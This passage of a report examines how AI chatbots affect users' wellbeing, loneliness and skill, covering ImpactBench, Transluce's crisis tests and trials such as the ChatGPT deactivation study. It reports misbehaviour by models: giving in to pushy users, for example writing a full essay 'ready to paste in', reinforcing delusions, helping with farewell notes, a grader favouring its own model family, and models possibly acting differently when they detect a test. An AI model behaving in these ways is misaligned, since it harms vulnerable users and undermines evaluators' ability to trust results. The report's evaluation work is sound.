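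ImpactBench calls each of these behaviours a metric. A model passes a positive metric if it shows a desirable behaviour, and passes a negative metric if it avoids an undesirable one. ImpactBench takes its metrics from 26 smaller benchmarks, some of which outside experts sent in. An AI model wrote the first drafts and people corrected them.

Another model then wrote three situations for each metric, with a teenage and an adult version of each situation. The learner might be at secondary school in the teenage version and in adult education in the adult one. Each situation includes a few planned moves, such as the learner mentioning at the third message that the enrolment deadline is close.

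Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six messages. It could respond freely to whatever the tested model wrote, but it tried to make that model fail, in this case by pressing for a straight recommendation. Claude Sonnet 5 also had planned moves, which kept the conversations comparable. With these moves, 6.1% of pairs of repeated conversations differed in whether they covered what was planned, compared with 18.9% without them.

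Some models responded well at first but complied when users pushed. In one conversation, a student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The tested model first prompted the student for their own ideas. When the student pushed, it wrote the thesis, the outline and the whole essay, which it described as "ready to paste in".

GPT-5.6 Luna graded the transcripts only on whether the behaviour was present. It received the conversation and the definition of the behaviour, but not the simulated user's instructions or any indication of whether the behaviour was supposed to be good or bad.

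Suppose a model invites the learner to weigh the options in four of the six conversations. Its score on this metric is 4/6, or 67%. There are 460 positive metrics with six conversations each, so these six are about 0.2% of the model's overall score for desirable behaviour. Adding the 349 negative metrics and running everything on ten models gives the full size of the test:

(460 + 349) × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations

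### What the ten models did

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The simulated users were trying to make them fail, so the second figure doesn't show how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary conversations. The two sets of metrics test different things, so the gap between the figures doesn't prove that avoiding undesirable behaviour is harder than showing desirable behaviour.

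Learning was the weakest of ImpactBench's 14 areas on both measures. Models showed behaviour that supports learning 45.9% of the time and avoided behaviour that undermines it only 16.3% of the time. Most acted like a tutor who gives a student the answers. They were also 26.7 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to suggest small steps that the user could try alone. ImpactBench did not test the special study modes that some companies offer, which might do better.

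The models' scores for avoiding undesirable behaviour varied much more (29.8% to 68.4%) than their scores for desirable behaviour (59.2% to 75.1%). A developer choosing between two versions of a model would probably learn more from the avoidance scores.

Like any index of wellbeing, the ranking depends partly on its weights. The main results count every conversation equally, so benchmarks with many metrics have more influence. Two of the 26 benchmarks supply more than half of the negative metrics. When each benchmark had equal weight instead, GPT-5.6 Terra still ranked first at avoiding undesirable behaviour, but GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second.

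### How models respond to people in crisis

For its August 2026 evaluation, Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Automated graders checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

The newer models did much better. They almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and they more often helped people find human support. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in 2% to 36%, depending on the model.

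The remaining problems mostly arose when users expressed distress indirectly, through a request for help with a task. Recent models would still help with a story about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few would help write farewell notes to relatives. Requests for stories are hard to handle because novelists also write about suicide, and refusing to help any of them would be a failure too.

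Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test with similar results, in which models generally handled open talk of suicide better than unclear cases across 300 role plays that 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. A third test, reported in October in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), seems less encouraging because chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. This doesn't necessarily contradict Transluce's finding, since models can refer people more often than they used to and still not do it often enough.

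These results also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Most outside testers use an API, a direct connection meant for programmers, while most of the public uses an app with its own instructions, memory and filters. Transluce compared the two and found that the apps are generally no safer, apart from their help banners. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the apps scored systematically lower than the APIs on identical prompts.

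Transluce could test the oldest models only through the API, because their makers had already removed them from the apps. The improvement since GPT-4o is therefore in the models themselves, and what users experienced at the time may have been different. ImpactBench tested models only through APIs. A developer can get results closer to what users will experience by testing the model inside the app it plans to launch, which outsiders usually can't do until launch.

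### Faults to look for

Anthropic's guidance for its research grants lists seven common faults in wellbeing tests. They are a useful checklist for deciding how much a score should count. The table applies them to ImpactBench.

| Fault | Does ImpactBench have it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody compares the grades with human ones | Mostly no, but outside experts checked only 18 of the 809 metrics |
| The criteria for passing are unclear | In places, especially for teaching |
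| A model grades itself or a relative | Yes |
| The test is unlike real use | Partly; the conversations have several turns, but the users push unusually hard |
| Small changes in wording shift the score | Not clearly; adding typing errors made little difference |
| Questions do not match a defined harm | Sometimes; experts found the examples adequate in 20 of 33 assessments |
| The test is so easy that all models score alike | No |

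The choice of grader would be the easiest fault to fix. GPT-5.6 Luna graded its own conversations and those of the closely related GPT-5.6 Terra, and these two models had the best overall scores. The Center for Humane Technology warns that AI graders tend to favour models from their own family, even when they shouldn't be able to tell which model wrote an answer. The two models may still have deserved the top scores. The transcripts are public, so anyone could check by having another company's model regrade them.

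The comparison with human experts is fairly reassuring at first sight. A panel of 19 outside experts read a sample of conversations, and the automated grader agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Some agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, then

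κ = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.67

which matches the figure that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report. The grader is about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

More than one expert reviewed only 36 of the panel's 162 conversations, and the experts disagreed on some questions. When they judged whether a model had taught in manageable steps, two experts gave the same grade (pass, borderline or fail) only 44.4% of the time. An automated grader can't be reliably right about good teaching if experts can't agree on what it looks like. The models scored worst on learning. Those low scores are a good reason to read the transcripts, but on their own they would be a poor basis for delaying a model.

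Anthropic also advises running each test several times and averaging the results, and using at least 100 different items for tests with long conversations. ImpactBench has 2,427 situations in total, well above that minimum, but only three for each metric, and the researchers ran each conversation once. A model's overall score is therefore much steadier than its score on a single metric. For example, one different reply could move a model's score on inviting learners to think for themselves by 17 percentage points.

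Models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated test and may then behave differently, a further weakness that running more conversations would not fix. The ImpactBench team tried to make its simulated users convincing, and its own experts rated 81.4% of a sample as somewhat or very realistic. The team still could not rule out that some of the behaviour it recorded, good or bad, was a response to being tested.

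### Does a good score mean that people do better?

A model can pass all six conversations about choosing a course with replies that would not clearly benefit every real learner. One learner might benefit by thinking harder, choosing well and finding the next decision easier. But another might have already thought about the choice for weeks and only want a second opinion, and a third might find the model's questions tiresome and ask a different chatbot.

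The same behaviour can help one person and harm another. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes simulations in which validation and reassurance reinforced the problem that made a user vulnerable. A test that gives higher scores for warmth could therefore favour a model that is harmful to such users.

A six-message conversation also can't show whether a chatbot is replacing time with friends. The chatbot used by the man in the new city could encourage him to call his friends, never claim to have feelings and pass every metric on dependence, while still taking up the evenings he used to spend with them.

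Some behaviours need less proof of harm than others. No trial is needed to know that a chatbot shouldn't help a suicidal person write a farewell note, and Transluce says that half of its 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The effects of milder behaviours are less certain. On one ImpactBench metric, models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of conversations. This could be a sign that the products hook people, or the models may mostly have been making polite offers of more help.

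A randomized trial could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to models with high or low scores and put every model in the same plain app so that nobody knew which one they had. They would follow everyone for several months, then compare loneliness, time with friends, life satisfaction and results on a supervised test without AI. They would also have to include people who stopped using their model, because users who don't want to think may quit a chatbot that makes them do so.

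The trial would need to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. This gives researchers about a four in five chance of finding a real difference of that size. For a difference of 0.1 SD they would need about 1,600 people in each group, and for 0.05 SD about 6,400.

Testing whether the score predicts effects across models would require several models at each end of the scale. If researchers compared only two, the one with the higher score might also be faster or more accurate. With more models, such differences would be more likely to even out. Researchers could also give one model two sets of instructions, so that the versions differed mainly in the behaviour under test. That would show more clearly whether the behaviour matters, but it would provide less evidence about whether the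 score predicts effects across models.

It would be wrong to assign people in crisis to a model that scores badly on handling crises, so the trial could validate only the metrics for milder problems. Assigning some volunteers to a model that scores badly on those metrics seems acceptable if the model is already on sale and they know the risks.

Like the tutoring trial in the first section, this one would finish too late to inform the launch of the models it studied. But if high test scores went with better outcomes, a developer could run the test in days and use the results to predict effects that take months to appear, at least until companies started training their models to pass the test.

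Archiwaranguprok and colleagues have not run this trial, and they call connecting their scores to real outcomes the "essential next step". They cite research suggesting that AI systems which prompt people to reason for themselves can strengthen their judgment, while unguided use can reduce learning. This research supports the choice of some metrics, but it doesn't show how much better off people would be with a model that scored 75% than with one that scored 59%.

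## Measuring effects on users' mood and social connection

To find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, researchers have to study people rather than transcripts. They have mostly used four kinds of study, and the man in the new city, who talks to a chatbot most evenings and sees less of his friends, could have taken part in any of them.

In a survey linked to usage logs, researchers ask chatbot users how lonely they are, look up how much they use the chatbot, and compare heavier users with lighter ones. In a trial of different ways of using AI, researchers randomly assign people to different versions, for example a chatbot that speaks or one that only types. In an adoption trial, they recruit people who don't yet use a chatbot and randomly choose who gets one. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay users to stop for a while and see whether they call their friends.

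| Design | What researchers compare | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey linked to usage logs | Heavy and light users, or the same users over time | Which users are doing well or badly | Can't separate AI's effects from people's reasons for using it |
| Trial of different ways of using AI | Users with randomly chosen versions or topics | Whether one way of using AI is better than another | Everyone uses AI, so nobody shows what life is like without it |
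| Adoption trial | People who start using a chatbot and people who do something else | The effect of starting | People may use a chatbot differently when a researcher tells them to |
| Deactivation experiment | Users who stop and users who carry on | The effect of interrupting a habit | Leaves out people who refuse to stop |

### Surveys of people who already use AI

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on December 2, 2026, reports on a survey of people who use its model Claude. In March the company asked 2,192 users about their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt, and how well they knew their own minds, and compared their answers with records of their use. It surveyed 624 of them again in September.

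*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that how much people used the Claude.ai chatbot was almost unrelated to any of the four measures. This held for minutes, active days, number of conversations and how long people had been users. With about 2,000 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.04, so Anthropic is unlikely to have missed a strong link by chance.

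Deliberate use was more clearly connected with wellbeing. Anthropic asked people whether they had chosen to use AI, whether they felt in control of how much they used it, and whether they sometimes turned to it out of habit. Those who used it more deliberately scored higher on all four measures, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring these correlations shows that deliberate use shares between 3% and 13% of its variation with each measure.

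This comparison is biased a little in favour of deliberate use over the usage logs. People rated both their deliberate use and their wellbeing, and someone who tends to give high ratings will give them on both, whereas the logs don't depend on people's ratings. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed account on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Anthropic tried to allow for this tendency, and the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened. Some of the link with self-knowledge may also come from asking nearly the same question twice, since people who know their own minds will probably say that they chose to use AI.

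Capability was the only one of the four measures to change significantly by September. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the decline.

The study had no comparison group of non-users, which matters most for the result about young people. Many of them start a course or a job in September, and beginners often feel less capable for a while. If young non-users' scores had fallen by 0.25 over the same months, Claude could explain only about 0.02 of the 0.27 fall among users. If non-users' scores had stayed flat, AI would be a much more likely cause, though users and non-users differ in other ways too.

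Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and those who felt worse may have been more or less likely to reply. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, although Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University quoted by Faisal, said it would have been fairly easy to use established ones. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives the scales' internal consistency as 0.60 to 0.69. This measures how closely answers to questions on the same subject agree, and 1 is perfect. Noise at that level would make a true correlation of 0.10 look like about 0.08, so a large effect would still be visible.

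Anthropic says its study can't show cause and effect. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports that the company plans to study young adults more closely and is working on a feature that lets people tell Claude how they want to interact with it. Adding an optional feature requires little proof of harm, but the study's correlations would be a poor reason to delay a model's release.

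People who use chatbots for company seem to have lower wellbeing. In August 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study of Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users who had few people around them and looked to the chatbot for emotional support. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that wellbeing was also lower among those who chatted more often and shared more personal information.

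These are also correlations, and lonely people have a reason to look for company. Following the same people over time can help show which came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries that found evidence for both directions. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did tended to become lonelier. But another event, such as a divorce, could lead someone to use a chatbot and later make them lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect.

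### A trial in which everyone used ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned each person to a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

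Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. People were randomly assigned to each kind of conversation, so the topics themselves probably caused these differences. A developer designing a voice or companion feature could use such evidence directly, but would have to decide whether a little more loneliness is worse than a little more dependence.

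News coverage focused on another result, that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less (Fortune, 2025). Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* adds that most users had a neutral relationship with ChatGPT and that the concern was about the 10% who spent the most time on it.

The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but participants chose how much longer to use it. The result about heavy use is therefore only a correlation, even though the trial was randomized. According to the MIT Media Lab, Cathy Mengying Fang warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful and pointed out that the trial had no group without a chatbot.

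### Giving people a chatbot

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial of 296 first-term students by the university's researchers. Some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked with a supportive chatbot, and some wrote one sentence a day in a diary.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person, and by about 2% among both those who used a chatbot and those who kept a diary, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the diary group, the 2% drop could have been mistaken for a small benefit of the chatbot. The chatbot's weak result is not obviously due to poor design, since the researchers based the chatbot, called Sam, on findings from relationship science (*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a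 Highly Supportive Chatbot*).

A longer trial had a more worrying result. Louis Fréget and two other researchers had people discuss their personal stories with a chatbot for a month (Fortune, 2026). On average, they enjoyed this more than the control group enjoyed its task. But compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested that talking with AI may sometimes keep people brooding, making them slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

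If a developer had asked these people only whether they liked the chatbot, it would have considered the month a success, much as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Trials disagree about whether companion chatbots reduce loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person.

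### Two weeks without AI

Most people use AI assistants for work and errands rather than company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this use affects people's social lives. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mainly for productivity.

The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day break made it harder for participants to guess what the study was about. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. For other chatbots used on a phone, the researchers relied on what people told them.

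Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. A fall of that size would move someone of median loneliness past about 4 in every 100 people. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Their lead in time spent socializing grew significantly during the break, though the average difference over the two weeks could have been due to chance. They did not work less. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely.

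In 7.7% of the written answers, participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. In Anthropic's interviews about relationships, 7% of 578 people said the opposite, that they now turned to AI instead of asking someone. These are small minorities, but asking AI instead of other people could plausibly make people lonelier, even if they don't use AI for company.

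The trial left out the people who value AI most, because participants had to be willing to stop using it for $40 a week. The Facebook trial by Allcott and colleagues had the same weakness. People in the two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the other group. The extra money might have contributed to the effect by paying for a few evenings out, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

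Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. The main comparison includes people who lapsed, so it probably understates the effect of a complete break. If lapsing removed all the benefit, the effect on those who kept to their break would be about 0.12 SD.

Dropout is a more serious problem. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group had left. If those who left the one-day group mostly had busy social lives and little time for surveys, those who stayed would be lonelier on average than the original group, and the two-week break would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues used statistical methods to allow for dropout, but these work only if the information collected about participants accounts for who left.

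The researchers also departed from their registered analysis, a plan published in advance to prevent researchers from later choosing the method that gives the most striking result. They had planned to compare the groups at the end, adjusting for each person's starting point. Instead they used a model that included every survey and people's demographic characteristics. They disclose this and report that a version of the planned method gave estimates of similar size and direction. That is reassuring about the size of the effect, but the estimates could still be much less certain under the planned method.

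The follow-up survey gives another reason for caution. People in the two-week group reported using AI less than the other participants did, but the difference was not significant among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records. Those records were noisy and covered only one product, so the self-reports may have been accurate. But some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, and there are no similar records for checking reports of loneliness.

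OpenAI funded the participants' compensation through a research grant. The researchers had already chosen to study ChatGPT, and report that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

### How many people a trial needs

The rule of thumb in the last section comes from a short calculation. If two groups have n people each, chance makes the difference between them vary from one trial to the next by about √(2/n) standard deviations, which is called the standard error. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect d has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away:

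d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD therefore takes about 175 people in each group, and detecting one a third as large (0.10 SD) takes about 1,570, nine times as many.

Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of at least 0.30 SD but found one of 0.10 SD, with about 250 people finishing in each group. They could detect the smaller effect because they surveyed people up to five times and compared each person's answers with their own starting point, which removes much of the noise. Their result implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. A simple comparison at the end of a trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to be that precise.

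Even so, the estimate could easily be too high. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial this precise would find a significant effect in the right direction about one time in five, and the estimates in those trials would average about 0.11 SD. Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overstate it, because only estimates that are high by chance reach significance.

The same caution applies to the 0.16 SD estimate at the follow-up. Its interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30 SD, so it isn't good evidence that the benefit grew after people went back to AI.

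The British Columbia trial found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. In a much larger trial, leaving Facebook improved emotional wellbeing by 0.060 SD, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025). Detecting an effect of that size with a simple comparison takes about 4,360 people in each group. The British Columbia trial had about 100 in each group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.40 SD, so it could have missed its chatbot being slightly better or worse than a diary.

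### Why the results conflict

| Study | People | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2,192 Claude users | Heavier and lighter use | Almost no link with wellbeing |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Ways of using ChatGPT | Personal topics slightly increased loneliness; heavier users were lonelier |
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | A chatbot, a human stranger and a diary | The stranger helped most; the chatbot matched the diary |
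| Fortune, on Fréget's trial | New conversations for a month | A chatbot and a control task | More loneliness and less time with people |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | A long break and a one-day break | Less loneliness during the long break |

Anthropic's finding that the amount of use barely matters and the finding that people feel less lonely when they stop could both be true. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used AI for longer each day did not. Perhaps AI mainly replaces the habit of asking other people. Someone who has lost that habit may miss much the same conversations whether they ask a chatbot five questions a day or fifty.

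Anthropic's result is harder to reconcile with the finding that heavy ChatGPT users were lonelier. The most likely explanation is that heavy users differ greatly from one another. A programmer who works with Claude for six hours and a teenager who spends six hours with an invented character would look alike in a usage log. Anthropic found that people who spent more time with its coding tool, Claude Code, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, perhaps only because they earned more. Combining such groups can produce a correlation near zero even if AI helps some people and harms others.

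The trials of companionship reach different results partly because they measure effects over different lengths of time. A chatbot can make someone less lonely for an evening but lonelier by the end of the month if it replaces a phone call to a friend. The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A lonely student might reasonably prefer a chatbot to being alone, but the British Columbia trial suggests that the student would do better if given another student's phone number.

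Starting to use AI is also a different experience from stopping. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao says that many earlier experiments had studied what happens when people start using AI, but that the team wanted to study sustained use because assistants were already common when it planned its trial. As fewer people remain who have never used AI, trials that introduce people to it will become harder to run, and the remaining recruits will be less typical.

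There is fairly good evidence that chatbots are a poor substitute for people, but the evidence that everyday use makes people lonelier comes mainly from one trial, which found a small effect. A larger repeat of that trial would be more useful than another survey.

### Testing one new model

Even if the effect of 0.10 SD is exactly right, a developer couldn't use it to decide whether to release its next model, because the trial took away every major assistant at once. A developer that delays a launch leaves its users with its previous model and all its competitors' models. Without the latest chatbot, the man in the new city would probably spend the evening with the one he already has.

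A break is not the exact reverse of a launch either. People in the trial knew they would get their assistants back in two weeks, and some may have treated the break as a chance to change their routine. They also stopped using them between May and July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. A new model might affect loneliness much less than AI as a whole does, but even a small product change could matter a good deal if it made the chatbot a more tempting companion.

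To measure a model's effect, a developer has to compare the model with what people would otherwise use. It could randomly give some users the new model early, keep others on the old one, and ask both groups after several weeks how lonely they felt yesterday and how much time they spent with friends. OpenAI already compares versions this way in its A/B tests, so it would mainly need to add the questions and wait several weeks before asking them.

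The difference would probably be small. If it were 0.02 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need about 39,000 responses from each group. If one user in 20 responded, the developer would have to ask nearly 800,000 people in each group. Few universities could do this, but OpenAI has more than enough users. It would still have to check that similar kinds of people responded in both groups, and find out how many had switched to another company's chatbot.

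The same method could test remedies. Zhao and colleagues want assistants to support contact between people rather than replace it. A developer could randomly assign some users a version that occasionally suggests asking a colleague or friend, then measure whether they spend more time with other people or just turn the suggestions off.

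## Measuring effects on skill

Researchers can find out how lonely people feel by asking them, because nobody else is in a better position to know. Asking people how skilled they are is much less reliable. The evening student from the first section, whose AI tutor gives her every solution, might honestly report that she is getting good at bookkeeping. To check, researchers have to test her on a set of books without the tutor.

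### Three measures of skill

A study can measure how well people perform with AI, how well they perform without it after a period of use, or how skilled they believe they are. Suppose 400 junior bookkeepers take a test, half of them use an AI tool at work for six months, and everyone then takes a similar test. The table gives invented average scores out of 100.

| | Everyone at the start | AI users after six months | Non-users after six months |
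|---|---|---|---|
| Score with AI | 72 | 90 | 74 |
| Score without AI | 60 | 55 | 64 |
| Score people expect without AI | 61 | 72 | 65 |

An employer who saw only the finished work would see the AI users improve by 18 points. Without the tool, they score 5 points lower than they did before, though they expect to have improved. Non-users gained 4 points from ordinary practice, so the tool's effect on the users' unaided skill is a loss of 9 points. A beginner's unaided score could rise from 20 to 40 even if the tool slowed her learning, because she might have reached 60 without it.

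Many sources of evidence cover only one of these measures. Anthropic's survey of Claude users, for example, asked how capable people felt. ImpactBench tests models rather than the people who use them, and the models did worst at supporting learning. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage records show what people do with AI but not whether they become better at doing it alone.

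### Learning with an assistant that gives answers

Bastani et al. (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured all three in nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The school had placed students in classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

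The conditions differed only during practice. One group had its textbook and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. The school's teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes.

On the practice problems, students without AI averaged 28 out of 100. GPT Base raised this by 14 points and GPT Tutor by 36. On the exam, students without AI averaged 32, and those who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower. This is the often-quoted 17% drop, or about 0.2 SD. Students who had used GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 2. GPT Tutor's hints prevented most of the harm but produced no measurable gain on the exam.

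The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. Wrong answers were probably not the main problem, though, because Bastani and colleagues found that exam scores were not clearly worse on the types of question where its reasoning was most often wrong. They conclude that students mainly used it as a crutch. If so, a more accurate model would not solve the problem by itself.

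The students misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. A developer that relied on their opinions would have missed the harm from GPT Base and seen a benefit from GPT Tutor that wasn't there. But the exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show what the students remembered at the end of the year.

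Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 SD. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the harm could be modest or very large. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, or finding errors in code, which people also need to do when they check code written by AI.

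How people used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI. But the programmers chose their own approach, and the better learners may have asked better questions. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to stop and understand the code.

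Even ten minutes of using AI can affect how well people work without it afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some participants could use GPT-5, which the researchers then took away without warning. On three more problems, the AI group solved 57% and the others 73%, and the AI group gave up more often. The researchers repeated the experiment with 667 people, this time testing everyone's ability beforehand and giving both groups a similar screen. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

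Adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group had probably had less practice that day and become less patient. This may do real damage if it happens every day. Researchers who test people just after taking AI away can also mistake annoyance for lost skill.

### Trials that found learning gains

The economist David Deming thought at the start of 2026 that AI without guardrails was clearly bad for learning. By November he had read 75 studies, mostly randomized trials, and become more optimistic. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) reports broadly positive results in 49 of them, mixed or null results in 16 and negative results in 10. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, so he also looked at the 14 studies he could confirm had registered their plans in advance. Nine of those were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set.

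Such a count gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and it combines very different tools. Still, the count makes it hard to argue that AI usually harms learning in experiments.

One of the larger gains was among British students revising for GCSE science exams, which they take at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that students with an AI tutoring platform averaged 13.95 marks on a later test, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual, a difference of 0.33 SD (interval 0.18 to 0.48). However, 31% of the students never took the final test, and more of them were in the group without AI. If the keenest students in that group left, the true gain is smaller.

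AI tutors also compare well with human ones. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. "Equivalent" here means within 0.25 SD, a fairly generous margin. In British classrooms, Google's LearnLM was as good as human tutors at helping students correct their misconceptions, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). That trial didn't measure long-term effects.

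Some learning gains from AI last at least a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised test scores by about 1 SD, and access to AI added roughly another 0.25 SD. A smaller advantage remained a week later. The students with AI didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, so in this case they failed to notice a benefit. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

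*Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks and found that lasting learning depended on how they practised with AI afterwards. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help.

Other gains disappear when people stop using the tool. *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 487 management consultants got ChatGPT and training for data science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants beat the comparison group on all three tasks, but the researchers found no evidence that the consultants had learned the skills. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), an AI tutor for mathematical proofs improved the homework of 148 students without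 significantly changing their exam results.

The design of the tool explains part of the disagreement. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a physics trial in which students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The tutor made them work through the reasoning themselves. Many of the positive trials tested tools built for teaching, while GPT Base and the programmers' assistant would do the work for users when asked.

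Developers of general models can't assume that users will get the benefits of a good tutor, because the same student may use a study mode one day and ask for a finished essay another. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines ordinary use, with data from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's launch. It reports that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study isn't a randomized trial, but it covers a much longer period than most randomized trials do.

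### Do experienced doctors get worse?

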